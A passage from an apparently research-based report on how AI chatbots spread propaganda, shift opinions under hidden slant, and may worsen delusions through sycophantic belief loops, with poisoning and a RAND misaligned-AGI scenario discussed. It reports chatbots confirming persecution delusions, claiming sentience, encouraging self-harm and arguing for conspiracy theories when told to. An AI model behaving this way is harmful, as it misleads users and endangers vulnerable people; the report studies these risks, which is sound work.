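NPR's low figure has the opposite problem, because an answer counted as a complete failure only if it got everything wrong. NPR called roughly one answer in five muddled, meaning that it fell between a complete failure and a clear debunking. When the testers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI did say that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end, so someone who read only the first few lines would have been misinformed.

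NPR also ran the same questions through four ordinary search engines, a comparison that most audits leave out. On 18 of the 120 first pages of results, or 15 percent, the only relevant links repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed completely in 12 of 180 answers, or about 7 percent. Including Russia's Yandex may have made the search engines look worse, and finding a false link is not quite the same as reading a false answer. Still, someone who switches from a chatbot to a search engine to avoid propaganda may be no better off. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, although Google's were mostly right and Bing's mostly wrong.

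Some audits count citations without judging the answers. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57 percent of responses about global conflicts. But a chatbot may cite a state outlet to report what a government claims, or to rebut it. In NPR's test, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results did. Citation counts can also be too low. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations, so GDI's testers had to read each answer to see where a claim had come from.

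Only a test with search switched off isolates what the model itself has learned. In a 2026 benchmark of this kind on Russian disinformation, described by The Decoder, Claude models ranked highest and Mistral's ranked in the bottom third. In GDI's audit, which had search switched on, Claude repeated disputed claims as often as Mistral did, though it flagged or contradicted many more of them. Even a model that resists propaganda well on its own may therefore be vulnerable when it uses search. The comparison is rough, because the tests used different questions and different versions of Claude, and another Claude model graded the benchmark.

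### How many people would see a false answer

An auditor starts with a known falsehood and asks a chatbot about it. This measures how likely the chatbot is to give a bad answer when someone asks that question, but not how often people ask it. Alyukov and colleagues note that for a user to get a bad answer, the user must ask a highly specific question on a poorly covered topic, and the chatbot's safeguards must then fail.

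Suppose a propagandist wanted a chatbot to give one false answer to 1 percent of a country's 50 million adults, or 500,000 people. At NewsGuard's failure rate of about one in three, 1.5 million people would have to ask about the claim, and at the Harvard rate of 5 percent, 10 million would. A claim that attracts so many questions will usually attract reporters and fact-checkers, whose articles then appear in the search results. It is therefore hard for a claim to reach many people and stay in a data void for long. This may be easier in a language with few independent news outlets, but most of these audits don't cover that case. Alyukov and colleagues and NPR both asked their questions only in English.

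Many people who ask a chatbot about an obscure falsehood have presumably met it somewhere else. Someone who asks why Ukraine bombed a monastery has already heard that it did, so the chatbot can confirm or correct the rumor but did not start it. In NPR's test, Russian forces had shelled the monastery, which was in Kyiv, and all six chatbots rejected the premise that Ukraine had bombed it. A chatbot that answers well may reduce the reach of a story that began on social media.

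People see AI summaries in search results without choosing to consult a chatbot. Google showed one for 27 of NPR's 30 questions, and its users cannot turn them off. But a summary appears only after someone searches for the subject.

Small percentages can still mean many people, because more than a billion people now use AI. If chatbots answered two billion questions a day, and one in a million concerned a planted falsehood, a failure rate of one in three would produce nearly 700 false answers daily. These numbers are invented, and the answers would be scattered across many countries and unrelated claims. Google objected to NPR's test, saying such queries are "rare". That is probably true, but outsiders cannot tell how rare they are. Alyukov and colleagues propose that AI companies release aggregated data on how people use their chatbots, which would let researchers replace the invented numbers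 with real ones.

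## How far a slanted chatbot shifts ordinary users' beliefs

People may not believe a false answer from a chatbot. Researchers have run large randomized experiments on how far chatbots shift opinions, but in most of them the chatbot was told to persuade people. The poisoning experiments produced milder models, which repeat a false or one-sided claim when the subject comes up. The persuasion results are therefore closer to an upper limit on a poisoned chatbot's effect than to a forecast of it.

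### Chatbots told to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these trials, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. They moved an average of 9.4 points further toward the chatbot's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. This average could reflect small shifts by everyone or large shifts by a few people, so it doesn't show how many changed sides.

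Views of presidential candidates moved less in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris after about six minutes with the chatbot that favored her. Most Americans probably already had firm opinions of both candidates. The effects were still larger than those of typical video advertisements, Lin and colleagues report. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, which may have made them wary (Nature Asia, 2025).

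Most of the change faded. A month after the British trial, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained among people who had talked to GPT-4o, the only model the researchers followed up. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up, which surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months after their conversations. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

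That experiment also helps explain why chatbots persuade. The chatbots moved opinion further than any of the groups of people the researchers compared them with, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. Their advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied. When the researchers made the chatbots write at human speed and length, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the chatbots did no better than debaters who had practiced against them. Someone who asks a chatbot one quick question will usually get far fewer than 37 claims.

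### Belief in things that are false

Policy questions seldom have a right answer, so these trials cannot show whether a chatbot makes people believe falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

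A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in the theories by an average of 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for them, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against them. Arguing against the theories had no clear advantage on average, but it produced large shifts more often. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16 percent moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief almost as much as the one without safeguards, by 11.9 points.

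Newer models varied much more. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build models that resist this kind of misuse, though most had not done so.

The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. Straight after the experiment, a second chatbot conversation rebutted the false claims, and belief in them fell below its starting level. But this correction came within minutes and addressed exactly what the person had just heard. Someone misled at home might wait months for a correction or never get one.

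Making a chatbot more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. In the British trial, 81 percent of the claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. For one version of GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78 to 62 percent when the model was instructed to rely on facts and evidence, the most persuasive strategy. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people, because a model instructed to make up information was no more effective. But when Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. The difference is probably due to the topics, since there are true arguments on both sides of a tax policy but few for a false conspiracy theory.

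An instruction to be truthful would probably protect less well against poisoning, because it works only if the model can identify which claims are false. Users are unlikely to catch those claims themselves. In the contest with the debaters, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

### When users don't know about the slant

People who ask for help with a task have less reason to be wary than people who have agreed to a debate. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) told 299 Democrats and Republicans only that they would be using AI to complete some tasks. Each person got a chatbot with hidden liberal instructions, hidden conservative instructions, or no slant.

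In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They drew up a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and revised it. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. All four changes differed significantly from those of people who used the neutral chatbot.

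The other task was closer to an ordinary search for information. Participants asked about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to dissolve, and four in five began by asking what the subject was. The slanted chatbots often shifted participants' opinions, even away from their own party's position. But on subjects that liberals tend to support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, which also moved participants from both parties toward support.

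People who noticed the slant were influenced about as much as those who did not, while those who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. The study was small, used the now outdated GPT-3.5, and deliberately chose subjects on which few people had firm views, but a later experiment supports its main result. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 people to consider changes to US defense spending. Those whose chatbot framed the question around particular values changed their budgets significantly compared with those with a neutral one, even though the chatbots did not use misinformation or openly partisan arguments.

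Writing assistants can influence people without holding a conversation. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favored one side, which changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

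The same research group has since repeated the result on more serious subjects, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Attitudes moved about half a point toward the assistant's view on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept its suggestions. Telling people that the assistant was biased, whether before or after, made no measurable difference.

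*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. Its participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant's suggestions had already determined which ideas they considered. A person can judge each suggestion sensibly and still end up with a lopsided view if the arguments for the other side never appear.

### Repeating a claim without arguing for it

The assistants in these hidden-slant experiments still had instructions to favor one side in everything they wrote. A model that has only learned a false claim would behave differently, and a shopping experiment suggests how much that difference could matter.

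In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 readers to choose an e-book from a catalog in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one. When a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8 percent did, which was not significantly more. When the chatbot had instructions to promote them, 61.2 percent did. Only about 22 percent of that last group noticed any bias.

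Choosing a free book is a trivial decision, and listing a book first differs from stating a falsehood. But the comparison is unusually well controlled, because the chatbot and its interface stayed the same and only the effort to persuade changed.

An experiment on history comes closer to testing an assistant that carries a slant from its training. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's ordinary summaries of two events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, with the Wikipedia entries. Nobody had asked GPT-4o to persuade anyone. According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), the study included 1,912 people, and those who read the chatbot's summaries gave slightly more liberal opinions of the events, with the average reader moving from leaning moderate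 to leaning somewhat liberal.

These opinion studies may still understate how readily people accept a simple false fact. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a bridge is closed usually has no view already and will probably believe the answer. None of the trials measured this kind of acceptance. A false fact can be much easier to plant than a new political opinion, but it tends to change less of what a person thinks or does.

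If a user doubts a false claim, the chatbot might also argue for it, as the model that gave the false baking temperature did. The exchange could then resemble the debates that Costello and colleagues staged.

### Trust, repetition and rival sources

Trust could make the effects larger in ordinary life. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in either direction, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. People who trust chatbots presumably use them more, so these two effects could partly offset each other. A chatbot that argued for a conspiracy theory also raised trust in AI slightly more than one that argued against it, so a misleading chatbot would not necessarily put its users off.

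The largest unknown is the effect of repeated use. The trials measured the effect of one or a few conversations, but a person may use the same chatbot for years. Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history study, says the effects "are modest but could compound". They could also level off, because a person who already agrees has little further to move. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions that still need testing.

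In a private conversation with a chatbot, nobody else is there to object to what it says. Its tendency to agree with the user, known as sycophancy, could also strengthen a belief the user already leans toward. It is less clear whether conversation persuades better than plain text. In the British trial, a chat with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Tailoring also made little difference in the British trial, adding less than half a point on average.

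Most people also hear from friends, newspapers and other websites, some of which will contradict a slanted answer. The trials left out these other sources, at least until the follow-up surveys, which is one likely reason the first measurements were so much higher than the later ones. Participants also paid attention to the chatbot, but Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain a long, fact-filled political discussion with one outside a survey. None of these experiments followed people using their own chatbots in everyday life, so it is unknown how much smaller the effect on their beliefs would be.

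Distrust makes a chatbot somewhat less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, some of whom first read a warning that it was biased against their party. The strongest warning reduced the change in belief by 28 percent, as people argued back more. Williams-Ceci's warnings had no such effect, perhaps because they did not appeal to party loyalty, or because people argue with a chatbot more readily than with a suggested sentence.

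In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, however, the chatbot gave the view most economists share, so the warning made people more resistant to good information. A public that had learned to suspect poisoned chatbots might resist their corrections as well as their falsehoods.

### From one conversation to a population

A measurable effect in a trial can become very small across a population, because most people never have the conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users and 5 percent of them raise a particular topic. Of those, 10 percent get a slanted answer, 3 percent of the people who get one change their view, and a third of those keep the change:

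100,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.03 × 1/3 = 5,000 people.

That is one user in 20,000. Changing one number at a time shows how much each matters.

| Change to the example | People who keep the new view |
|---|---|
| None | 5,000 |
| Half of all users raise the topic | 50,000 |
| One user in a million raises the topic | Fewer than 1 |
| Everyone who raises the topic gets a slanted answer | 50,000 |
| Half of those who get a slanted answer change their view | About 83,000 |
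| 14% keep the change, as in the ten-month follow-up | 2,100 |

Doubling any of the four percentages doubles the result, so the most important are those that could realistically change the most. The share who keep the change can at most triple. The share who change their view seems to have the most room to grow, but the higher figures would need a chatbot that argues its case or a question on which people have no opinion. Even the conspiracy chatbot without safeguards moved only 7 percent of people by 40 points or more.

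The share of users who raise the topic varies most, from perhaps half during a war or a blackout to almost none for an obscure rumor. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, makes the same argument about digital persuasion in general. These numbers are also linked, because popular topics attract press coverage, which makes both a slanted answer and a lasting change of mind less likely.

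Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that a biased model could sway a whole population if many people used it. That is possible only if the slant affects subjects that people raise constantly, or if many small slants add up. A general political lean in a model's answers fits these conditions better than a planted falsehood about one event.

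A few thousand people can still matter when a decision is close. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. But if the 5,000 people in the example were spread evenly, a state with 5 percent of the users would have only 250 of them, and some of those would not vote or would vote as they had always intended. A change of opinion also does not reliably lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that chatbots could get people to sign petitions and donate money, but their effects on attitudes did not predict those on behavior.

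The number of people affected matters less when those people hold power. The RAND researchers are concerned about attacks on particular officials, which would not need to reach thousands of people to do harm.

A small group could also grow if its members convinced others. Costello and colleagues tested a first step toward this by asking people, before and after the chat, to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by about 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that share rose by less than nine points, a change that could have been due to chance. Private belief had risen by more than 20 points, so many of the people whose belief grew stronger were apparently not ready to defend the theory in public.

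## Whether chatbots can cause delusion or distress on a mass scale

The persuasion trials are a poor guide to whether a chatbot could cause delusions. Participants changed their opinions, but a few minutes of rebuttal could change them back, while a delusion persists despite rebuttal and often comes with other signs of illness. The evidence on delusions comes from hospital records, company data and saved conversations, and it concerns ordinary commercial chatbots that nobody is known to have poisoned.

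### The belief loop

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and keep alive in each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. A user mentions a suspicion and the chatbot treats it as reasonable. The user becomes surer and puts the suspicion more strongly, and the stronger version is now part of the text from which the chatbot produces its next reply. (A chatbot need not believe anything for this to work. It only has to write as if it did.)

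The chatbot contributes to the loop through sycophancy, because fine-tuning rewards answers that people rate highly, and people like to hear that they are right. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, judgments or actions.

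Memory keeps the loop going because the model receives the whole conversation so far at every turn, and some products also store facts about the user between conversations. A suspicion from Monday can still shape the replies on Friday. Long sessions give the chatbot more material to adapt to and are less like the short exchanges on which developers have mostly tested it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users drifting toward delusion over days or weeks, with no single moment at which the danger appears. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, also point to the chatbot's tendency to invent facts, which can appear to support a mistaken idea.

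The user contributes to the loop through ordinary habits, such as preferring evidence that fits what they already think. Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be strongest in people with psychosis, who tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence. Many of them are also isolated, with nobody nearby to question beliefs such as that the neighbors are spying on them.

To illustrate the idea, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user whose colleagues had gone to lunch without them, and another copy played the chatbot. Different instructions produced five kinds of user and six kinds of chatbot, and each of the 30 pairings ran ten times. A third copy scored the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Paranoid messages from the chatbot predicted more paranoia in the user's next message (a coefficient of 0.365),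 and the effect in the other direction was larger (0.524).

The simulation had no human participants, and a language model playing a patient cannot fall ill. It shows that two models with suitable instructions will follow each other's tone. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

Even a real loop need not run out of control. Suppose that a one-point rise in a user's conviction comes back, after one exchange with the chatbot, as a further rise of *g* points. The total rise is then

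1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *g*), as long as *g* is less than one.

The original point grows to a total of 1.33 if *g* is 0.25, and to 10 if *g* is 0.9. If *g* is one or more, it keeps growing unless something outside the loop stops it. This would explain how the same chatbot could be harmless to nearly everyone and disastrous for a few. But nobody has measured *g* in a person, and it would change with how they have slept, their mood and who they are with.

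### Inside the conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use they or their families considered harmful. Many of the 19 came from a support group. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The Stanford-led team used a language model to check every message for 28 kinds of content, such as declarations of love or claims to be conscious. The model's labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9 percent of the time in a sample of 560, so percentages based on them are approximate.

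Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5 percent of the users' messages. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 percent of their messages (more than 80 percent, according to the paper's introduction), attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent. Nine of the 19 logs contained home-made scientific theories, for instance about traveling faster than light. One user, who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

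Some of the patterns look like the loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it within its next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have both talked longer and fallen in love.

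The study cannot show how often any of this happens. Moore and colleagues selected people who reported harm and then left out logs without signs of delusion, so every log they analyzed contained some. They also had no logs from heavy users who stayed well. If a chatbot flatters everybody, those logs would contain just as much flattery, and sycophancy alone could not explain why these 19 people became deluded.

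### How common the cases are

RAND researchers found 49 documented cases, according to Kiplinger. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review, cites 36 cases from the media, in which delusions took from less than 48 hours to several months to appear. The two collections may include many of the same people. Neither gives the total number of chatbot users its cases came from, and an unknown number of other users have become ill without a journalist or a doctor writing about it.

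The most quoted rate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that about 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. Together the two figures give

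800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week.

That number is alarming, but it counts people who showed signs of illness to a chatbot, whatever had made them ill. Dohnány and colleagues say that about 3 percent of people experience psychosis at some time. If those people had symptoms for an average of just 1.4 years out of 60 years of adult life, the share of adults with symptoms in any week would be

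0.03 × (1.4 ÷ 60) = 0.0007, or 0.07 percent,

even if nobody had ever built a chatbot. The 1.4 years is an invented figure, and many people who are ill would not reveal it to ChatGPT. But the calculation shows that OpenAI's estimate is compatible with chatbots causing no psychosis at all. It is equally compatible with their causing some.

OpenAI also warns about false alarms, which are a serious problem when a condition is rare. Suppose 100 users in a million are ill, and a detector finds all of them but wrongly flags one healthy user in a thousand. It will flag about 1,100 people, only 9 percent of whom are ill.

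Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without showing researchers the text. They found severe potential for "reality distortion", meaning that the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief or supplied invented information, in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In one group of these conversations, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to endorse users' claims that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. The claims became more elaborate over 30 to 50 or more exchanges.

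Distortion came mostly from sycophantic approval of what users already believed, and less often from falsehoods the chatbot made up. In most of the patterns the researchers identified, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Both findings fit the belief loop. However, the category is wider than delusion, because the distorted beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking. A user who wrongly concludes that an ex-partner is a narcissist has a distorted belief but is not psychotic.

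About one in 2,100 conversations (0.048 percent) showed signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it. Sharma and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, since few people return to a chatbot to report what they did next. The figure could also be too high, because the classifier saw only the conversation and may have counted some true beliefs as distorted, such as a user's belief that a colleague was plotting against them.

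Searches of hospital records come closer to a count of patients. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013 percent, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. According to PsyPost, researchers in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in a region of 1.4 million people. Moore and colleagues report that the search found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have been harmful, a count that covers mental health in general, not only delusions.

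| Source | What it counted | Result | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Manipulating Minds* | Documented cases | 49 | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week | About 0.07% | ChatGPT's weekly users |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 1.5 million Claude conversations |
| Danish records study | Patients for whom a chatbot may have been harmful | 38 (0.07%) | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients |
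| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use | 28 (0.013%) | 215,712 mental health patients |

These percentages are similar but do not confirm one another. Bergson and colleagues write that their rate "converges" with OpenAI's, but theirs is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of users in a week, whatever the cause of their symptoms. The hospital figures are also probably too low, because a chatbot appears in the notes only if somebody mentioned it and a clinician wrote it down.

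### Causing, worsening and coinciding

So many people use chatbots that some overlap between chatbot use and psychosis would occur by coincidence. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that people with psychosis have built delusions around the technology of their time for more than a century, including satellites and websites. At Vanderbilt, Bergson and colleagues found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, which suggests that chatbots did not cause those delusions.

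Heavy chatbot use can also be a result of mental illness rather than its cause. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep little and talk a great deal, and a chatbot is available late at night when friends are not. A family that later finds thousands of messages may reasonably but mistakenly conclude that the chatbot caused the illness. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* asks whether chatbots drive people crazy or catch the attention of people who "were crazy already."

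There is better evidence that chatbots worsen existing symptoms. Bergson and colleagues judged from the notes that the chatbot had amplified earlier symptoms in 18 of their 28 patients. In six others it had become the subject of the delusion. It had apparently set off new symptoms in only three previously healthy patients, and one patient fitted no category. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a chatbot worsening the symptoms of a man in his 30s whose mania followed drug use. It supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The psychiatrists consider the chatbot one of several factors, but not the main one.

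Tests of ChatGPT make it more plausible that chatbots can worsen delusions. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that three versions of ChatGPT often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to messages like those a person with psychosis might write. GPT-5 did better than the free version, which most people use.

The Vanderbilt finding that attracted most attention was that 17 of the 28 patients, or 61 percent, were in their first episode of psychosis. The share was 18 percent among psychotic patients who had used a chatbot harmlessly, and 29 percent among those who had delusions about AI without documented use. These figures do not show that chatbots made healthy people psychotic, because most of the 28 patients had a history of mental illness. Of the 28, 24 had already received outpatient treatment, 25 had taken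 psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital.

Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, offers another explanation in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Early psychosis is bewildering, and people going through it are "hungry for answers". Someone who has been ill for ten years may already have an explanation, or a doctor to call. Age could also contribute, since these patients were younger than those with delusions about AI (median age 27.5, against 36.5). The study covered 28 patients at one hospital, so it cannot separate these explanations. It also provides little evidence about particular products. Twenty-four of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o, later notorious for its sycophancy, but chatbot use was growing at the same time.

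The evidence that a chatbot can cause psychosis in a healthy person is a few individual cases. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, report new-onset psychosis in a 26-year-old who had been using a chatbot. Such a case shows that the illness began during chatbot use, but not whether it would have begun anyway. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that current evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. That seems right about causing psychosis, but it is too cautious as a practical guide to whether chatbots worsen it. Clinicians have seen this happen in enough patients to ask about chatbots routinely, though nobody has yet proved it with a controlled comparison.

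Clinicians' impressions are hard to turn into rates. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarizes a *New York Times* survey of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. One forensic psychiatrist found that chatbots had intensified delusions in two of about 30 people she had evaluated for violent felony charges, which is a high proportion of a very unusual group.

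### RAND's analysis

*Manipulating Minds*, by Elina Treyger, Joseph Matveyenko and Lynsay Ayer, examines whether any of this threatens national security. It considers three scenarios. In the first, epistemic drift, many people's beliefs gradually lose touch with reality. In the second, weaponization, an adversary deliberately uses chatbots to cause delusions, either widely or in chosen groups. The third involves a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system with broadly human abilities whose aims conflict with people's interests.

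There is little evidence for judging these scenarios. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security* explains that estimates of the danger depend on how one defines the condition, and that the known cases cannot establish its scale or cause. Most, but not all, of those cases involved people with earlier mental health conditions. RAND treats the belief loop as a leading theory of how the delusions arise. The theory implies that a message alone would seldom be enough to cause one, because the user also has to take part in the loop.

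The researchers found technical, biological, market and strategic limits on what an attacker could achieve. The biological limit, according to Kiplinger, is that many people are not susceptible. This is probably the firmest of the four, since hundreds of millions of people have used sycophantic chatbots without becoming psychotic. But a person's susceptibility can change. Drugs brought on mania in Shah and Morrin's patient, and someone who is safe this year may be less so after a bereavement.

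RAND objects on strategic grounds that false beliefs are hard to turn into action. A hostile state usually wants something specific, such as a canceled arms shipment, and a person with delusions is a very unreliable means of getting it. The objection is weaker for an attacker who wants only disorder. Even then, people with delusions do not coordinate, and most would suffer privately or end up in a hospital.

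AI companies would probably spot a campaign, and fine-tuning weakens what a model learned in pretraining. People also divide their time among competing chatbots with different training. This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users when RAND's report came out, and rival developers draw on much of the same public web.

RAND concludes that near-term scenarios are likely to be limited and unlikely to affect people in key security jobs. It is more concerned about the manipulation of particular people or groups, and about what advanced future systems might do. A few deluded people in powerful positions could do more damage than a thousand cases scattered across a country. That does not make a targeted attack likely to succeed, and RAND has no better evidence on whether one would than it has on mass effects.

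Of these scenarios, the limits constrain epistemic drift least, because it can happen without an attacker or illness. Dohnány and colleagues say they do not know whether the general population should expect subtle drifts of belief. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with at least moderate potential to distort users' beliefs, judgments or actions became more common in Claude's user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. They do not know why, and the mix of users leaving feedback may have changed over that period.

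### Distress without delusion

Unlike delusion, panic and despair do not require a false, fixed belief, but a chatbot could still frighten many people at once only if an event such as a blackout led them all to ask it the same question. A chatbot answers people one at a time and only when asked, whereas the Hawaiian missile alert frightened a population because everyone received the same trusted message at once.

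Many people are already distressed when they turn to a chatbot. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.2 million people. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. As with psychosis, these figures do not measure how much of the distress chatbots cause.

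How a chatbot responds can matter a great deal. In the chat logs Moore and colleagues studied, users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 percent of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. The conversations had already gone badly, and most were with an older model. In OpenAI's own tests of difficult conversations about suicide, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for its predecessor.

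Over the longer term, chatbots could raise or lower a population's overall distress. Dohnány and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and MIT that linked prolonged daily use to loneliness and emotional dependence, mainly in the most isolated participants, though lonely people may also turn to chatbots more. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders more than being on a waiting list did. That trial tested a product designed for patients, so it offers little reassurance about general-purpose chatbots.

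### Whether poisoning could raise the rate

No published experiment has tested whether poisoned training data makes delusion or severe distress more common. A direct test would mean trying to make volunteers ill, which no ethics committee should approve. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis*, citing RAND, treats data poisoning as one route to widespread effects, but this is a claim about what might be possible. Any answer has to draw on evidence about poisoning and evidence about delusion, which are hard to combine.

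The poisoning experiments planted a particular claim or preference, such as a wrong baking temperature or praise for one carmaker. In the Claude conversations, the most common problem was that the chatbot agreed with whatever the user said. Delusions also concern the user's own discovery, enemies or romance with the chatbot, which nobody writing a web page could know in advance. A planted falsehood might give people who are already falling ill a new subject for their delusions, as satellites did for earlier patients, without making more people ill.

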